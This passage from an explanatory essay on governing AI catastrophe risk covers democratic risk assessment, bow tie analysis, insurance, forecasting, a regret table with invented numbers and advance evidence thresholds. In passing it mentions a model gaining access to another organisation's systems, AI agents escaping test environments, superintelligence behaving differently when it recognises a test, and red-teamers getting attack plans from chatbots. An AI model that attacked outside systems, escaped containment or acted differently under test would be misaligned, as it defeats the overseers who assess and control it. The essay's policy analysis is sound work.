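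The value of this approach depends on the kind of danger. Bales assumes that many people and institutions keep power, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent pursues an insatiable goal. A government that prepared only for this future could be helpless in a sudden takeover. But some measures would help in both cases. Securing hospitals and power stations, for example, would reduce ordinary damage and make them harder for an AI system to seize.

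### Democratic assessment

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to a small, unrepresentative group judging risks for humanity. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has shaped the study of existential risk. They say this approach combines the hope that technology will create beings who live better lives than humans, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the view that the far future should usually take priority.

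Cremer and Kemp think these values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology possible. Under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree. They cite a survey in which, even among philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

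"Democratising Risk" (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) recommends studying how humanity could end separately from the questions of how bad that would be and what kind of future is best. It also calls for researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and for democratic deliberation to influence which risks society takes. Experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe and leave citizens to decide what chance is acceptable. Choosing those citizens by lot would avoid the self-selection that affects surveys of AI safety researchers.

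Cremer and Kemp want assessors to include "response risk", the danger that a remedy will itself do harm. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments react to a threat by concentrating power. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This correlation doesn't show that the provisions caused the deaths, because poorly run governments may both rely on emergency powers and handle disasters badly.

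Democratic assessment need not lead to weaker precautions. Cremer and Kemp ask why scholars who attribute most extinction risk to new technologies so rarely discuss stopping them. They point out that governments agreed in the 1970s to ban military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. A public panel might likewise choose to ban superintelligence where experts would prefer to manage its development.

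If the danger is real, the slowness of citizens' panels is a problem. Kornbluh describes an investigation for the US Congress in which people posing as attackers tried four leading chatbots and got usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid in under 12 hours each time. A panel that met for a year could not respond to such a discovery in time, but it could decide beforehand how much risk justifies withdrawing a product and leave officials to apply the rule.

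Citizens may also neglect probability, as people did in the experiments with electric shocks, and their conclusions may depend on which experts they hear. *The Stories We Govern By* found that each camp in the AI debate presents its own remedy as the only one, so a fair panel would need to hear from every camp.

### Methods from other industries

Engineers and safety officers have long experience of assessing accidents that have not happened yet. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques that companies trying to build human-level AI could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They strongly recommend three:

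- systematic lists of the types of risk;
- the Delphi method for collecting expert judgements;
- risk matrices, which rank dangers by severity and either likelihood or society's vulnerability to them.

Another of the techniques, bow tie analysis, would have suited the incidents at Anthropic. Assessors draw the event they fear in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and then mark the safeguards on each side. Here the event would be a model gaining access to another organisation's systems, the causes would include a faulty setup and the model's willingness to attack, and the consequences would include stolen data and damaged systems. The method is meant to prompt questions before an incident, and it might have led someone to ask what would happen if the test environment were connected to the internet after all, though that question is easier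 to see in hindsight.

These techniques reduce the influence of vivid stories because assessors have to list causes and safeguards whether or not a danger frightens them. They work less well for superintelligence than for aircraft. Engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail, but there are no such records for superintelligence, which might also behave differently if it recognised a test. Koessler and Schuett accept that the techniques are not enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, and want companies to test models for dangerous abilities as well.

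*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers would have to specify what happens in a disaster and how much it costs, which leaves less room for vague alarm or reassurance. The method suits a cyberattack on a power grid but not extinction, since nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

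Forecasts can also hold assessors accountable if people will live to check them. Pessimists and sceptics could agree on a test of whether AI can do open-ended research by the end of 2027, and state beforehand how likely a pass would be if the pessimists' theory were right and if it were wrong. Both sides could then use the result to work out how far to revise their estimates, as Anna did with the alignment trial.

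The hard part is finding events that both sides accept as informative. The short-term questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament did not show whether worried or unworried forecasters understood AI better.

### A regret table

Even with better methods, people may disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Governments can then compare how much they would regret each policy if they turned out to be wrong. In the illustration below, which uses invented numbers, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 points, and the danger is "real" if AI will cause a catastrophe unless policy changes.

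| Policy | Cost | Ordinary harm prevented | Cut in the chance of catastrophe if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 2 | 1 percentage point |
| Resilience spending | 10 | 12 | 3 percentage points |
| Licensing | 10 | 0 | 10 percentage points |
| Moratorium | 100 | 0 | 40 percentage points |

If the danger is real, a moratorium that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 40 percentage points saves an expected 400 points. The moratorium itself uses up 100 points, so the government gains 300. If the danger is not real, the government loses the 100 points and gains nothing. The next table compares each policy with doing nothing. Regret is the number of points a government loses by wrongly adopting or rejecting a policy.

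| Policy | Gain if the danger is real | Gain if it is not | Regret if adopted needlessly | Regret if wrongly rejected in the dangerous world | Worth adopting if the chance of real danger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 | anything |
| Resilience spending | 32 | 2 | 0 | 32 | anything |
| Licensing | 90 | −10 | 10 | 90 | above 10% |
| Moratorium | 300 | −100 | 100 | 300 | above 25% |

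With these numbers, incident reporting and resilience spending are worthwhile whatever the odds, because the ordinary harm they prevent already covers their cost. Whether licensing and a moratorium are worthwhile depends on the odds. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI researchers' median of 5% would reject both. At Samotsvety's 25%, licensing would be justified and the moratorium would exactly break even, while Irving's 50% would justify all four policies.

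A government that refused to use probabilities might try to minimise its largest possible regret. It would adopt all four policies, since wrongly rejecting any of them does more harm than adopting it needlessly. Like the maximin rule and strong forms of the precautionary principle, this approach favours drastic action even when the danger is very unlikely.

The results for licensing and the moratorium also depend on the invented numbers. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000 points, perhaps because the total included future generations, the moratorium would be worth adopting at any probability above 2.5%. If foreign companies ignored it and it cut the risk by only 10 percentage points, it would only break even in a world where catastrophe was otherwise certain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that licensing could make society more fragile. If so, it might do harm in both worlds.

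A policy is "no regret" only if it does enough good even when the danger is absent. If resilience spending prevented only 4 points of ordinary harm instead of 12, it would be worth adopting only if the chance of danger were above 20%. Releasing advanced models openly could have the opposite pattern to licensing. If it gained 5 points in the safe world and lost 45 in the dangerous one, it would make sense only if the chance of danger were below 10%.

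The policies people can support despite their disagreement may achieve too little. Together, incident reporting and resilience spending cut the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world from 100% to 96%. People who fear catastrophe can support both and still consider them hopelessly inadequate. Agreeing on cheap measures postpones the argument about expensive ones, so it is important to learn more in the meantime.

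### Evidence thresholds agreed in advance

Governments could use what people learn by deciding now which evidence would trigger a stronger policy. A law could require licences once AI agents passed an agreed test of open-ended research, or once companies reported a certain number of serious escapes from test environments. Suppose a government puts the chance of real danger at 5%, which is too low to justify licensing in the table. If it then observes something three times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, its estimate rises to about 14%, and licensing becomes worthwhile.

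Such thresholds address bias directly, because each side has to say what would change its mind before it knows the result. Neither a pessimist who would demand a moratorium whatever the result nor a sceptic who would always reject one can meet this requirement. Thresholds also make incident reporting more valuable, since it supplies the evidence for judging whether they have been met.

A threshold is useless if it leaves too little time to act. If a test revealed a dangerous ability three months before it could cause a catastrophe, and a parliament took a year to pass a licensing law, the law would arrive nine months late. Legislators would have to pass the law before the test and have a dangerous result bring it into force. They would also need an agency able to carry it out. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments will need years to build the capacity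 to govern transformative AI, so they cannot wait until it exists to start. If the danger never came, building that capacity would have wasted some money but not held back the technology.

Who controls the threshold also matters, because a company can drop limits it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its commitments to pause. A legal threshold is harder to abandon, especially if independent testers decide whether a model has crossed it. The same law could specify what evidence would end the restrictions, such as several years of agreed tests without a serious failure. Otherwise, a government's rules could remain in force after the evidence that prompted them had changed.
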